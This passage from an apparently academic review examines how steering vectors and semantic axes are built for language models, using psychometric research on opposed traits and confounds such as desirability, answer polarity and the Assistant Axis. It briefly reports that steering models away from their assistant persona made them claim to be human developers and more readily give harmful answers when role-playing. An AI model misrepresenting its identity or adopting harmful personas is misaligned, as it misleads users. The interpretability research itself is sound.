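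In *SemAxis*, An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) tested how much the choice of words matters. They took ten positive words and ten negative words, and built an axis from each of the 100 possible pairs. They scored each axis by how often it ranked a positive word above a negative one, so guessing would score 50. The average was 78.2. "Good" and "bad" scored 92.4, but "happy" and "evil" scored only 67.2. Good antonyms differ in only one respect, whereas "happy" and "evil" differ in more than one, since "happy" describes a feeling and "evil" a moral quality.

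Adding more words made the axis depend less on which pair was chosen. When An and colleagues supplemented each word with its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding, the average score rose to 80.6 and the worst to just over 71. The complete hand-picked lists scored 92.2, about as well as the best single pair, and using them did not require knowing in advance which pair was best. One drawback of automatic expansion is that a word's nearest neighbours often include its antonym. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) addresses this by collecting each word's vectors from sentences that bring out the contrast between the poles. Its 723 axes average between nine and ten adjectives per pole.

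Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-H2A*, tested how many words each pole of an axis needs. To control a robot's face, they built axes for pleasantness, arousal and dominance in six language models. They took the most extreme words from a lexicon of human ratings and looked up their vectors in each model's unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into scores for possible next tokens. They varied the lists from 10 to 80 words per pole and tested the axes on 300 other words. The axes were unstable with short lists, improved as the lists grew, and levelled off at about 50 words per pole. At that length, their correlation with human ratings was 0.76 to 0.84 for pleasantness and 0.57 to 0.71 for dominance.

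Longer lists may have done better partly because their words were milder. Liu and colleagues ranked the words by extremity and took them from the top, so longer lists were less extreme on average. The most extreme examples of a trait are evidently not always the best ones. An and colleagues found that poles made from the most extreme words in two sentiment lexicons scored 77.8 and 67.5, the first slightly below the average for a single pair and the second well below it.

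These axes measure emotion in a model's activations and do not steer its output. Their readings depend on more than vocabulary. In each of 200 sets of sentences, Liu and colleagues placed the same cheerful remark in good circumstances, where it was sincere, and in bad ones, where it was sarcastic. The pleasantness reading was 0.19 lower for the sarcastic version, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Researchers usually validate an axis by comparing it with human judgement. *Semantic projection* (2018) counts how often an axis ranks two items in the same order as human raters do, such as whether an alligator is more dangerous than a dolphin. Joseph and Morgan (2020) found that word embeddings matched survey data closely on average across 17 dimensions, but much better for gender than for race, which has no obvious pair of antonyms. *Anchoring race* (2026) found that, of several kinds of word list, sub-Saharan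 African and European names gave the most stable axes, and that American names generalised less well. An unreliable axis can thus reflect a poor list, a poorly defined opposition, or both.

### Requirements for steering prompts

These two literatures suggest five requirements for the prompts that define a steering vector. Some have evidence from models, but others are based only on an analogy with questionnaires.

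| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Define both ends in writing | Analogy with questionnaires |
| Use several wordings for each end | Tests on word axes; paraphrase test on steering vectors |
| Make the ends equally extreme | Analogy, with indirect support from word axes |
| Include intermediate examples | Tests on word axes; analogy for prompts |
| Check on held-out wording | Tests on word axes and on activations |

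A written definition of a trait should state whether the other end of the scale is the trait's opposite or its absence, and whether the scale measures intensity or frequency. Questionnaire developers also ask people to rate how well each question fits the definition and the definitions of similar traits. A judge could rate prompts the same way, which would probably reveal overlaps like the one between Nghiem and colleagues' power-seeking and corrigibility prompts before anyone built a vector.

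The finding about 50 words does not mean that a steering vector needs 50 prompts, because a prompt contains many words and produces many responses. But a large number of responses can't compensate for a small number of prompts. Suppose each prompt's wording adds its own random shift to the activations, with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and each response adds further noise with variance $\sigma_r^2$. With $P$ prompts and $R$ responses per prompt, the variance of a pole's average is

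$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{PR}.$$

The original persona-vector pipeline uses five prompts per pole and 200 responses per prompt, so it averages the noise from individual responses over 1,000 responses, but the noise from wording over only five prompts.

Nghiem and colleagues' paraphrase test, which used five prompts per pole, gives a rough idea of how many prompts would help. If the original and paraphrased vectors differ because of independent noise that shrinks in proportion to the number of prompts per pole, $P$, the expected cosine between them is about $1/(1+r/P)$, where $r$ is the noise from one prompt pair relative to the squared length of the underlying vector. The average cosine of 0.88 at $P=5$ implies that $r$ is about 0.7. Twenty prompts per pole would then raise the cosine to about 0.97, while a single pair would lower it to about 0.6. Twenty prompts would raise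 the cosine of their least stable vector from 0.65 to about 0.88. These estimates are probably optimistic, since paraphrases keep the meaning of the original prompts and vary less than prompts written from scratch.

If one end is more extreme than the other, the vector includes intensity as well as the trait. In the love and hate example, if the hateful text is only half as strong, at (0, 0.5, 0.5), the opposite contrast becomes (1, −0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, −1, 0), which turns the vector by 30 degrees. Strong wording may be a problem even when the ends match. Jebb and colleagues summarise a study in which using words like "always" instead of "usually" in the statements made a single trait look more like several. One way to check that the ends match is to score each on its own one-ended scale and adjust the prompts until the averages are similar, although 80 for cruelty may not be as extreme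 as 80 for kindness.

Intermediate examples can be used to test whether the axis puts responses in the right order as well as separating the ends. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024) combines pole words with human ratings of where other words fall, which improves the axis. For a steering vector, one could write prompts for five levels of caution and project the responses onto the vector. Five levels make ten pairs, and a vector that swapped two neighbouring levels would order nine of them correctly. The middle prompt should specify moderate caution, because an instruction to be "neutral" could produce responses unrelated to risk.

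The last requirement is to test the vector on wording that wasn't used to build it. The persona-vector pipeline holds back half of its questions but keeps the same system prompts, so it doesn't test whether the vector depends on a phrase in those prompts. Holding back one or two prompt pairs would test this. Changing the language is a stricter test. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt their axes for a small Qwen model from Chinese words, the correlation for pleasantness was 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the English version. Held-out examples should differ from the originals in sentence structure as well as subject, since shared grammar may have improved the results for denials in Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' test on unseen symptoms of depression.

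## Opposites that turn out to be separate dimensions in people

Wu and Henriksson built their optimism vector by contrasting optimistic responses with pessimistic ones, so adding it should make a model both more optimistic and less pessimistic. In people, these may be two separate changes. Several studies have found only a weak correlation between people's optimism and pessimism scores, and many psychologists now treat them as different traits.

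The argument for separating such pairs has two premises:

1. If two traits are the ends of one dimension, people's scores for them correlate at close to −1 after researchers correct for measurement error.
2. For some pairs of apparent opposites, the corrected correlation is much weaker than that.

It follows that those pairs are not single dimensions. The logic is valid, but both premises are open to dispute.

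### The correlation to expect from perfect opposites

Random measurement error weakens a correlation. A questionnaire score reflects the trait and also chance influences, such as a misread question. The reliability of a scale is the share of the variance in its scores that does not come from chance. Chance errors on one scale are unrelated to those on another, so they add to the variance of each score without adding to what the two have in common. To undo this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

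$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_1R_2}}.$$

Suppose two scales each have a reliability of 0.70 and their scores correlate at −0.45. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is −0.45/0.70, or about −0.64. Perfect opposites would correlate at −0.70 on these scales before correction.

Even after this correction, −1 is often the wrong target. Russell and Carroll (1999), in *On the Bipolarity of Positive and Negative Affect*, argued that earlier research on moods had wrongly expected the same correlation from opposites in every study. The expected value depends partly on whether the response scales have one end or two. Suppose that mood runs along a single line, with sadness below zero and happiness above it, and that people's moods follow a normal distribution centred on zero. On two-ended scales, the correlation is −1. On one-ended scales, happy people all score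 zero for sadness, however happy they are, and sad people all score zero for happiness. The correlation is then the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of each:

$$r=\frac{-\frac{1}{2\pi}}{\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{2\pi}}=-\frac{1}{\pi-1}\approx-0.467.$$

For this reason, Yik (2007), in *Culture, Gender and the Bipolarity of Momentary Affect*, treats any correlation between −0.47 and −1 as consistent with two moods being opposites. The −0.47 figure also assumes that the average person's mood is neutral. If the average mood is one standard deviation happier than neutral, the figure weakens to −0.40.

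Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which raises their scores on both scales. If the variance of this habit is $k$ times the variance of the trait, the expected correlation between perfect opposites is $(k-1)/(k+1)$ rather than $-1$. Correcting for reliability does not help, because a habit that affects every answer looks just like a trait.

| Conditions | Expected correlation between perfect opposites |
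|---|---|
| Two-ended scales, no error | −1 |
| Two-ended scales, reliabilities of 0.70 | −0.70 |
| One-ended scales, no error, average person neutral | −0.47 |
| One-ended scales, no error, average person one standard deviation happy | −0.40 |
| One-ended scales, reliabilities of 0.70, average person neutral | −0.33 |
| Two-ended scales, agreeing habit with half the trait's variance | −0.33 |

The first premise is therefore false as stated. In *The Phoenix of Bipolarity* (1999), a reply to the psychologists David Watson and Auke Tellegen, Russell and Carroll instead propose comparing the observed correlation with the one that a single dimension would produce under the same method. By that standard, the corrected correlation of −0.64 in the example is evidence against perfect opposites if the scales have two ends, but not if they strictly have one. Real scales can fall between these cases.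 In one analysis by Watson and Tellegen, the same response format seemed to work as a two-ended scale for "happy" and a one-ended scale for "sad".

### Optimism and pessimism

The standard questionnaire for optimism is the revised Life Orientation Test, which Scheier, Carver and Bridges published in 1994. Respondents rate how much they agree with ten statements. Three are optimistic, such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best", three are pessimistic, such as "If something can go wrong for me, it will", and four are filler. The test's developers saw optimism and pessimism as opposite poles, so they reversed the scores for the pessimistic statements and added them to the scores for the optimistic ones.

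Jiang, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Core Self-Evaluations Mediate the Associations of Dispositional Optimism and Life Satisfaction*, tested whether optimism and pessimism were one trait or two in 627 Chinese students. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify which underlying traits produce which answers and then measure how well that model reproduces the correlations in the data. One of their measures of fit was the comparative fit index (CFI), which has a maximum of 1 and which they required to be at least 0.95. A model with one trait had a CFI of 0.837, while a model with separate traits for optimism and pessimism had a CFI of 0.979.

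The one-trait model is equivalent to the two-trait model with the correlation between the traits fixed at −1. Comparing the models therefore rules out a perfect negative correlation, but it does not show how far the true correlation is from −1. The students' optimism and pessimism scores correlated at −0.40. If the true correlation were −1 and random error alone had weakened it, the scores' reliabilities would have to average about 0.40, which would mean that most of the variation in the scores was noise.

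Dutch studies found even weaker correlations. *Causes of Individual Differences in Adolescent Optimism* (Mavioğlu, Boomsma and Bartels, 2015) covered 5,187 adolescent twins and 999 of their siblings, and found that the six statements formed two factors with a correlation of about −0.30. *Optimism and Mental Health in Adolescence* (Kennes, Peeters and colleagues, 2021) found −0.32 in a sample of 459. The second figure is an estimate for the underlying traits, so it already allows for random error. The response format is also unlikely to explain the weak correlations, because a pessimist can strongly disagree with an optimistic statement instead of stopping at zero.

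The wording of the statements is a more serious alternative explanation. The optimistic statements are all worded positively and the pessimistic ones negatively, so a factor for pessimism could instead reflect how people respond to negative statements. Two of the three pessimistic statements, "I rarely count on good things happening to me" and "I hardly ever expect things to go my way", describe not expecting good things rather than expecting bad ones. Someone who tends to agree with statements, or who overlooks "rarely" and "hardly ever", will seem both optimistic and pessimistic.

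Kennes and colleagues compared the two-trait model with a rival in which all six statements measure optimism and the three positive ones also measure a response style, such as wanting to make a good impression:

| Model | CFI, Jiang and colleagues | CFI, Kennes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.837 | 0.924 |
| Optimism and pessimism | 0.979 | 0.968 |
| Optimism and response style | not tested | 0.979 |

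The rival model fitted about as well. Kennes and colleagues preferred the model with optimism and pessimism partly because it treats them as distinct, but whether they are distinct is the point in dispute.

The rival model requires a very large response style. If the underlying correlation is −0.32, the negative statements share only about 10% (0.32 squared) of what the positive statements have in common, and the response style would have to account for the other 90%. The positive statements also predicted positive emotions better than the negative statements did, with correlations of 0.61 and −0.43. This would be odd if the positive statements mainly measured a habit of answering, although someone who wants to make a good impression might exaggerate both their optimism and their happiness.

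Mavioğlu and colleagues compared identical twins with other siblings and estimated that the genetic influences on optimism and pessimism correlate at −0.57, while the environmental influences that siblings don't share correlate at only −0.21. Random error weakens the environmental correlation but mostly doesn't affect the genetic one, because one twin's chance errors are unrelated to the other's. Optimism and pessimism may therefore be more strongly opposed than they appear from the scores. The genetic correlation is still well short of −1, but a heritable response style could also explain that.

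This questionnaire can't show whether optimism and pessimism are separate traits, because content and wording always change together. A better one would add statements such as "I expect bad things to happen to me" and "I rarely expect bad things to happen to me". If the answers then grouped by content, the traits would be separate, and if they grouped by wording, the second factor would be an artefact. Kennes and colleagues conclude that pessimism is more than a lack of optimism. That may be true, but these answers seem unable to show it, because two of the three pessimistic statements describe a lack of optimism.

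Keeping optimism and pessimism scores separate can still be useful in practice. *Optimism/Pessimism and Associations with Life Event Perceptions* (2025) cites an evaluation by Scheier and colleagues in which the pessimistic statements often predicted outcomes better than the optimistic ones.

### Positive and negative affect

Psychologists use "affect" as a general term for moods and emotions. They argued for more than 40 years about whether positive and negative affect are opposites, but much of the disagreement came from the labels.

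The circumplex, a common map of affect, has two axes at right angles. One runs from unpleasant to pleasant, with "sad" and "happy" at opposite ends, and the other runs from low to high activation. In 1985, Watson and Tellegen proposed rotating the axes by 45 degrees. One of the new axes, which they called positive affect, runs from sluggishness to excitement. The other, negative affect, runs from relaxation to distress. High positive affect combines pleasure with high activation, so contentment does not count as high positive affect because it is pleasant but involves little activation.

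These two axes can be independent even if pleasant and unpleasant feelings are perfect opposites. Let $x$ be pleasantness and $y$ be activation, and suppose that they are uncorrelated, with means of zero and equal variances. Positive affect is $x+y$ and negative affect is $-x+y$. Their covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}[(x+y)(-x+y)]=\mathbb{E}[y^2]-\mathbb{E}[x^2]=0.$$

Like the habit of agreeing described earlier, activation raises both scores, and it removes the negative correlation between them when its variance equals the trait's.

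Watson, Clark and Tellegen built this independence into their questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule. Respondents rate ten words for each axis, such as "excited" and "inspired" for positive affect and "scared" and "ashamed" for negative affect. Neither "happy" nor "sad" is on the list. *There Is No Happiness in Positive Affect* (LaRowe, Connell Bohlen and Williams, 2024) explains that the developers kept words that were strongly related to one axis and only weakly to the other. A low correlation between the two scores therefore results from how they chose the words, and is not evidence that pleasure and displeasure are independent.

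LaRowe and colleagues examined 135 papers from 14 psychology journals and found 57 that relied on the rotated model or its questionnaire. In 30 of these, the researchers mistakenly treated positive affect as including all pleasant states, negative affect as including all unpleasant ones, or both. The mistake was more common in papers that cited Watson's work to explain what affect is (70%) than in those that did not (37%).

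Watson and Tellegen themselves agreed that happiness and sadness are opposites. They described their two axes as bipolar in 1985, but by 1999 they and their colleagues had renamed them positive and negative activation and regarded both as unipolar, with low positive activation meaning only the absence of that activation. The questionnaire had not changed, so its scores alone evidently do not determine what the low end of a scale means.

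The debate was also about measurement error. In 1993, Green, Goldman and Salovey argued that random error and consistent answering habits hide the opposition between moods. After modelling these errors, they estimated a correlation of −0.84 in their first study. Tellegen, Watson and Clark replied in *On the Dimensional and Hierarchical Structure of Affect* (1999). They accepted that happiness and sadness form a largely bipolar dimension, but maintained that positive and negative activation are relatively independent. Russell and Carroll noted that even the activation scores correlate at between −0.43 and −0.58 after allowing for error, so they are not fully independent.

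Rafaeli and Revelle (2006), in *A Premature Consensus*, rejected even the point both sides agreed on. They analysed the moods of 3,896 American students, who rated about 70 words on scales from "not at all" to "very much". "Happy" and "sad" correlated at only −0.23. One-ended scales and random error could explain much of that weakness, but they less easily explain why 15 other words correlated more negatively with "happy" than "sad" did. On a map of all the words, "happy" and "sad" were 120 degrees apart, while "active" and "inactive" were almost exactly opposite. The correlation between the underlying traits of happiness and sadness was −0.36, far weaker than the −0.84 that Green and colleagues found.

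Rafaeli and Revelle also tried to change the two moods separately by showing students film clips of about nine minutes. In their first experiment, students who watched part of the horror film *Halloween* were less happy than students who watched grazing animals, but no sadder. This is weak evidence that the moods are separate, because on one-ended scales, someone who moves from cheerful to neutral along a single line also becomes less happy without becoming sadder. The students' ratings of the many other words are better evidence, and they make it reasonable to doubt that "sad" is the exact opposite of "happy".

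### Mental illness and wellbeing

Keyes's two-continua model treats mental illness and mental wellbeing as related but separate dimensions, so a person can have a disorder and still lead a satisfying life, or have no symptoms and little wellbeing. In a review by Iasiello and colleagues, 82 of 83 studies supported the model, but the studies used different methods and thresholds.

*The Importance of Measuring Mental Wellbeing in the Context of Psychological Distress* (Mason Stephens, Iasiello and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common set of tests, using three criteria adapted from Cacioppo and Berntson's work on attitudes. The researchers applied them to questionnaires on distress and wellbeing that 2,065 Australian adults had completed twice, at least 30 days apart.

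The first criterion is that some people should score high on both. Of the 2,065 participants, 23 (1.1%) were "flourishing" while reporting severe depression, anxiety or stress. Mason Stephens and colleagues compared this with an expected number of zero, but random error alone would misclassify a few people. The questionnaires also covered different periods, the past week for distress and the past month for wellbeing, so someone who had a terrible week in an otherwise good month could score high on both. If distress and wellbeing were completely unrelated, about 158 people should have been in this group, so the result is much closer to what opposites would produce.

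The second criterion is that wellbeing should not fall steadily as distress becomes more severe. The results depended on the kind of distress:

| Severity | Median wellbeing by depression | By anxiety | By stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| Mild | 44 | 45 | 43 |
| Moderate | 39 | 43 | 40 |
| Severe | 26 | 34 | 32 |

Wellbeing fell significantly with each step up in depression severity. For anxiety and stress, the drop from mild to moderate was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against a single dimension, because the medians still fell and a small drop is hard to detect. Mason Stephens and colleagues got a clearer result from a regression that used all three kinds of distress to predict wellbeing. Depression accounted for nearly all of the predictive power.

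Depression and wellbeing scores are opposed partly because the two questionnaires overlap. The depression questionnaire includes being unable to "experience any positive feeling at all", and the wellbeing questionnaire includes often feeling happy, so the depression scale partly measures the absence of wellbeing. Anxiety's natural opposite is calm, so its weaker relationship with wellbeing is not surprising.

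The third criterion is functional independence, which means that something can change one trait without an equal and opposite change in the other. The traits can still be correlated. Between the two assessments, distress and wellbeing both rose substantially in 2.7% of participants and both fell in 4.2%, while 30% changed in opposite directions. Distress also explained 38% of the variance in wellbeing beyond age, gender and employment, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.62. Both questionnaires had a reliability of about 0.94, so correcting for random error strengthens the correlation only to −0.66. However, the response scales started at "never", and one-ended scales can produce a correlation this weak even for perfect opposites. These figures are therefore weak evidence that general distress and wellbeing are separate dimensions. The case for separating anxiety from wellbeing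 is better.

### Mixed feelings

Ambivalence is the hardest case for a single dimension because a point on a line can't be near both ends at once. One person who is very happy and very sad at the same moment would refute the idea that these moods always exclude each other. Larsen and colleagues, whose work Rafaeli and Revelle cite, found mixtures of happiness and sadness in people who had just watched the film *Life Is Beautiful*, were moving out of a dormitory or were graduating from college. They also found mixed reactions to disappointing wins, such as winning $5 instead of $12. But people may have switched quickly between the two feelings and reported both, and a questionnaire completed after the event can't easily distinguish this from feeling both at once.

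People also seem to differ in how often their moods mix. *Emotional Intelligence as Evaluative Activity* (Robinson, Asad and Irvin, 2023) describes a study that correlated repeated reports of positive and negative affect separately for each participant. The correlations ranged from −0.82, close to perfect opposition, to 0.12. In another study, people rated their positive and negative feelings about 20 things, such as exercising and secrets. The average correlation was −0.85, so most attitudes were not very mixed.

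Robinson and colleagues found that job satisfaction and dissatisfaction were more strongly opposed in employees who did well on tests of emotional intelligence. In three samples, the two correlated at between −0.63 and −0.73 among employees with above-average scores, and at between −0.03 and −0.48 among the others. They suggest that emotionally intelligent people evaluate things more decisively. Careless answering could also explain the difference, since it would both lower test scores and weaken the correlation. If the difference is real, however, satisfaction and dissatisfaction may be close to opposites for some people and nearly separate for others.

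### From people to activations

These studies measure how traits vary among people, not how any one mind represents them. Suppose that happiness and sadness are perfect opposites at every moment, but some people have stronger moods than others. Over a month, people with stronger moods will report more of both. The monthly scores for happiness and sadness could then be uncorrelated or even positively correlated, although nobody was ever happy and sad at once.

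Independent scores do not imply separate mechanisms either. In *Affect and the Brain's Functional Organization*, Rohr, Okon-Singer and colleagues (2013) scanned 65 resting adults whose positive and negative affect scores were uncorrelated. Both scores were related to the strength of connections involving a shared set of brain regions, although each was also related to connections of its own. The sample was small, but the result shows why one can't infer the structure of a brain, or of a neural network, from questionnaire correlations. Russell and Carroll likewise say that their model's axes need not match the biological mechanisms behind people's reports.

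Language models learn from text, and a sentence can be consistently optimistic even if its author is not. A model might therefore represent optimism and pessimism as opposites even when people's scores for them are only weakly related. It might also represent traits that are strongly opposed in people as separate dimensions. Evidence that two traits are independent in people doesn't show that they are independent in a model, but it is a good reason to test the pair in the model before using one as the comparator for the other.

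The algebra of positive and negative affect does carry over directly, and it shows how such a test could mislead. Suppose again that a model has one coordinate running from hate at −1 to love at 1, and another for intensity. Love and hate are perfect opposites in this model. With neutral text at (0, 0), the absence contrast is (1, 1) for love and (−1, 1) for hate. These vectors are at right angles because the shared intensity cancels the opposition, so a researcher who compared them might conclude that love and hate are independent. Activation hides the opposition in the mood questionnaire in the same way.

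## Other differences that enter the contrast

A steering vector can be misleading even when the two traits are exact opposites in the model, because a difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of text. If the evil responses are also longer and more theatrical than the kind ones, the vector for evil includes length and theatricality. Psychologists encountered this problem with desirability in the 1960s, since most trait words also praise or criticise the person they describe.

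### Description and desirability

"Thrifty" and "stingy" both describe someone who spends little, but the first is praise and the second is criticism. "Generous" and "extravagant" both describe someone who spends a lot, again with opposite verdicts. In 1967, the psychologist Dean Peabody used sets of words like these to separate what a trait word describes from how favourably it describes it. Each word can have two coordinates, one for saving and one for desirability:

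| | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Saves money | thrifty (1, 1) | stingy (1, −1) |
| Spends money | generous (−1, 1) | extravagant (−1, −1) |

The natural opposite of "thrifty" is "extravagant", and subtracting it gives

$$(1,1)-(-1,-1)=(2,2).$$

This vector has a cosine of 0.71 with the saving axis, and half of its squared length comes from desirability. Stingy and generous people both score zero on it, so a monitor for thrift built this way couldn't tell a miser from a philanthropist. Stingy minus generous gives (2, −2), which is at right angles to the first vector even though both subtract a spender from a saver. To isolate saving, one can average the two savers and subtract the average of the two spenders:

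$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1,1)+(1,-1)\bigr]-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(-1,1)+(-1,-1)\bigr]=(2,0).$$

The same four words can isolate desirability instead. Adding thrifty minus extravagant to generous minus stingy gives (0, 4), so saving cancels and only desirability remains. Tremmel and Wahl (2023), in *Gender stereotypes in leadership*, used this method to measure how favourably 194 people saw leaders without asking them directly. The respondents rated typical, male and female leaders on Peabody's 32 adjective pairs, and the combined ratings were often more favourable for female leaders than for male ones. They also listed words they associated with each kind of leader and marked each word as positive, neutral or negative. On that measure, women rated their words for female leaders more negatively than their words for male leaders. Desirability evidently depends on how it is measured, which matters to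 anyone who wants to subtract it.

Balancing desirable and undesirable words at each end cancels desirability only if the gaps in desirability match, and with real words they don't match exactly. *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors* (Peabody and Goldberg, 1989) uses ratings on 57 pairs of antonyms to calculate each pair's loading, or correlation, on a few underlying factors. Thrifty–extravagant loads 0.18 on general evaluation and 0.53 on a descriptive factor that runs roughly from impulsiveness to self-control. Generous–stingy loads 0.39 and −0.46. If we treat these loadings as coordinates, which is only an approximation, savers (thrifty and stingy) minus spenders (generous and extravagant) comes to 0.53 + 0.46 = 0.99 on self-control and 0.18 − 0.39 = −0.21 on evaluation. Some undesirability remains because "generous" and "stingy" differ more in desirability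 than "thrifty" and "extravagant" do.

Another of Peabody and Goldberg's results shows how much contrasting good people with bad ones can exaggerate the similarity between traits. Students rated one person they liked and one they disliked. On 14 scales for qualities like friendliness, kindness and politeness, the average correlation was 0.29 within the liked and disliked groups, but 0.59 when Peabody and Goldberg pooled the two groups. Steering vectors that each contrast a good persona with a bad one could look alike for the same reason.

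Separating what a trait word describes from how desirable the trait is seems to improve personality measurement in people. *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives* (Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody, 2001) found that people's self-ratings agreed better with their peers' ratings of them on scales that held desirability constant than on ordinary scales.

But the method doesn't work for every trait. In his follow-up study, *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984), Peabody explains that the 1967 study omitted adjectives whose description he could not separate from their evaluation. Peabody and Goldberg likewise found no opposite for friendliness or conscientiousness, and labelled the other ends "nonaffiliation" and "nonconscientiousness". Evil is harder still, because a desirable form of evil is close to a contradiction. Desirability is part of the trait's meaning,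 so removing it completely would change the trait.

### Warmth and sycophancy

A response can be warm or cold, and sycophantic or candid, which gives another square of four cells. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, wanted to steer a model to be both warm and candid, as a good therapist is. When they plotted their examples by position on the two steering vectors, the warm and candid cell was almost empty.

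Ogasawara and colleagues tried to keep sycophancy out of the warmth examples. They had language models write 1,000 sets of five replies, ranging from very cold to very warm, with instructions to keep the facts, the advice and the degree of agreement with the user the same within each set. The warmth steering vector used only the very cold and very warm replies. For sycophancy, they took examples from an existing dataset.

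The researchers suspect that the cell is empty because some examples show both traits. However, their check makes this unlikely for the warmth examples. In 503 of the sets, the correct reply had to contradict the user, and a reviewing model that didn't know the warmth labels found that none of the replies, at any level of warmth, endorsed the user's mistake. The overlap could instead come from the sycophancy examples, which the researchers did not match for warmth, or from the model itself, which may represent friendliness and agreement together.

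Steering showed the overlap too. The figures below are the percentages of test questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer:

| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with corrected coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Steering against sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points, while steering toward warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged. This may mean that matching worked, so the warmth vector contains little sycophancy even though the sycophancy vector contains warmth. The evidence is weak, though, because the warmth vector barely raised warmth either, and sycophancy was already high.

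Even the matched replies differed in length. The very warm reply was longer than the very cold one in 79.5% of the sets, and the average difference across all sets was 7.7 words. A classifier given only the word count sorted replies into cold, neutral and warm with 48.3% accuracy, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common class. Adding six other surface features, such as punctuation and the number of times "we" or "you" appeared, raised this to 65.6%. A classifier that used the words themselves reached 74.3%. Some of these features may be part of warmth, since people have good reason to say "we" when they are being warm, but the word count is more likely to be a confound.

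### Yes and no

The format of the examples can create a large difference unrelated to the trait. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) studied six persona datasets in which a model answers each question "Yes" or "No". "Yes" shows the trait in half of the questions, and "No" shows it in the other half. As in Panickssery and colleagues' method, the question cancels within each pair, but the answer word does not.

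Let $t$ be half the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No", and let $b_i$ be the part of pair $i$'s difference that comes from the behaviour. Each pair's difference is then

$$\delta_i=\pm t+b_i,$$

with a plus sign where "Yes" shows the trait and a minus sign where "No" does. Nguyen and colleagues call the direction of $t$ the answer-polarity axis. If "Yes" shows the trait in a share $p$ of the pairs, the average difference is

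$$\bar\delta=\bar b+(2p-1)\,t.$$

At $p=0.5$ the second term is zero, so a balanced dataset gives a steering vector that doesn't push the model toward "Yes". With 80% "Yes" pairs, $0.6t$ would remain, and the vector would partly make the model answer "Yes" regardless of the question.

This leftover could be substantial, because the axis is prominent in individual pairs. In a dataset of 700 pairs, the differences formed two clusters of 350, one for each answer, at all 32 layers. Assigning the answers at random would nearly solve the problem in a dataset that large. With random assignment, the typical leftover for $N$ pairs is $1/\sqrt{N}$ of $t$, which is about 4% for 700 pairs and 14% for 50. Deliberately balancing the answers removes it completely and takes no extra effort.

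Many multiple-choice datasets randomise only which answer is labelled A and which is labelled B. This cancels a preference for either letter but not a preference for a kind of answer, such as accepting a proposal. Ogasawara and colleagues' vectors for power-seeking and corrigibility had a cosine of 0.75, which is surprising for two traits that seem opposed. Perhaps both vectors include agreement, since a corrigible model agrees to a proposed correction and a power-seeking one may agree to an offer of influence. Counting the acceptances at each pole would help test this guess.

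### Shared speakers

Two vectors can also be similar because of who supplied the examples. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, built emotion vectors for Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Each vector was the average activation over 800 recordings of an emotion minus the average over neutral recordings. Ten speakers supplied all the recordings.

The vectors for anger, happiness and surprise pointed in similar directions. To find out how much of this similarity came from the voices, Kuli split the speakers into two groups of five and compared vectors from one group with vectors from the other. The cosines between different emotions fell by about a third, and Kuli attributes this drop to speaker identity.

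If each speaker contributes equally to the emotional and the neutral recordings, the subtraction cancels the speaker's ordinary voice but not the way that voice changes under emotion. Someone who gets louder for every strong feeling adds loudness to all the vectors. The original vectors also shared one set of neutral recordings, so any peculiarity of that set appeared in all of them, while the split vectors used different neutral recordings. Some of the third may therefore come from the shared neutral set or from the noise in smaller samples.

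The overlap remained large without shared voices. The two groups' anger vectors had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, while anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, so changing the speakers changed the vector nearly as much as changing the emotion. Steering worked less well as a result. When Kuli steered Moshi towards anger, an emotion classifier gave the resulting speech an average probability of 0.33 for happiness and 0.18 for anger. The sadness vector, which pointed in a different direction, worked well.

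The model did distinguish these emotions internally. A classifier trained on its activations at one of the steered layers separated anger, happiness and surprise with 68% accuracy, against 33% by chance. The absence contrast probably hid the distinction because all three emotions are more excited than neutral speech. This is the same problem of shared intensity as in the love and hate example.

### The Assistant Axis

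A chat model's default persona is another likely source of similarity between trait vectors. *The Assistant Axis* subtracts the average character from the default assistant to get a vector that measures how close a model is to this persona. In all three models tested, this vector was close to the direction along which the characters varied most, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer.

Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to say that they were someone else. Qwen 3 32B, playing a software debugger, normally gave its own name and maker, but when steered it introduced itself as a human developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering in this direction made the models' prose mystical and theatrical. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful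 character.

The paper's 240 trait vectors varied mainly along a similar direction, with traits expected of an assistant, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, at one end and traits like flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. Most contrasts between a good trait and a bad one therefore probably include some movement along the Assistant Axis. This could partly explain the negative cosines that Nghiem and colleagues found between their desirable and undesirable traits, even if the traits are otherwise largely unrelated.

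How much of a contrast such as evil against helpful is just movement away from the assistant? If $v$ is the contrast and $a$ is the Assistant Axis, the share of the contrast's squared length that lies along the axis is

$$\cos^2(v,a)=\frac{(v\cdot a)^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2\,\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

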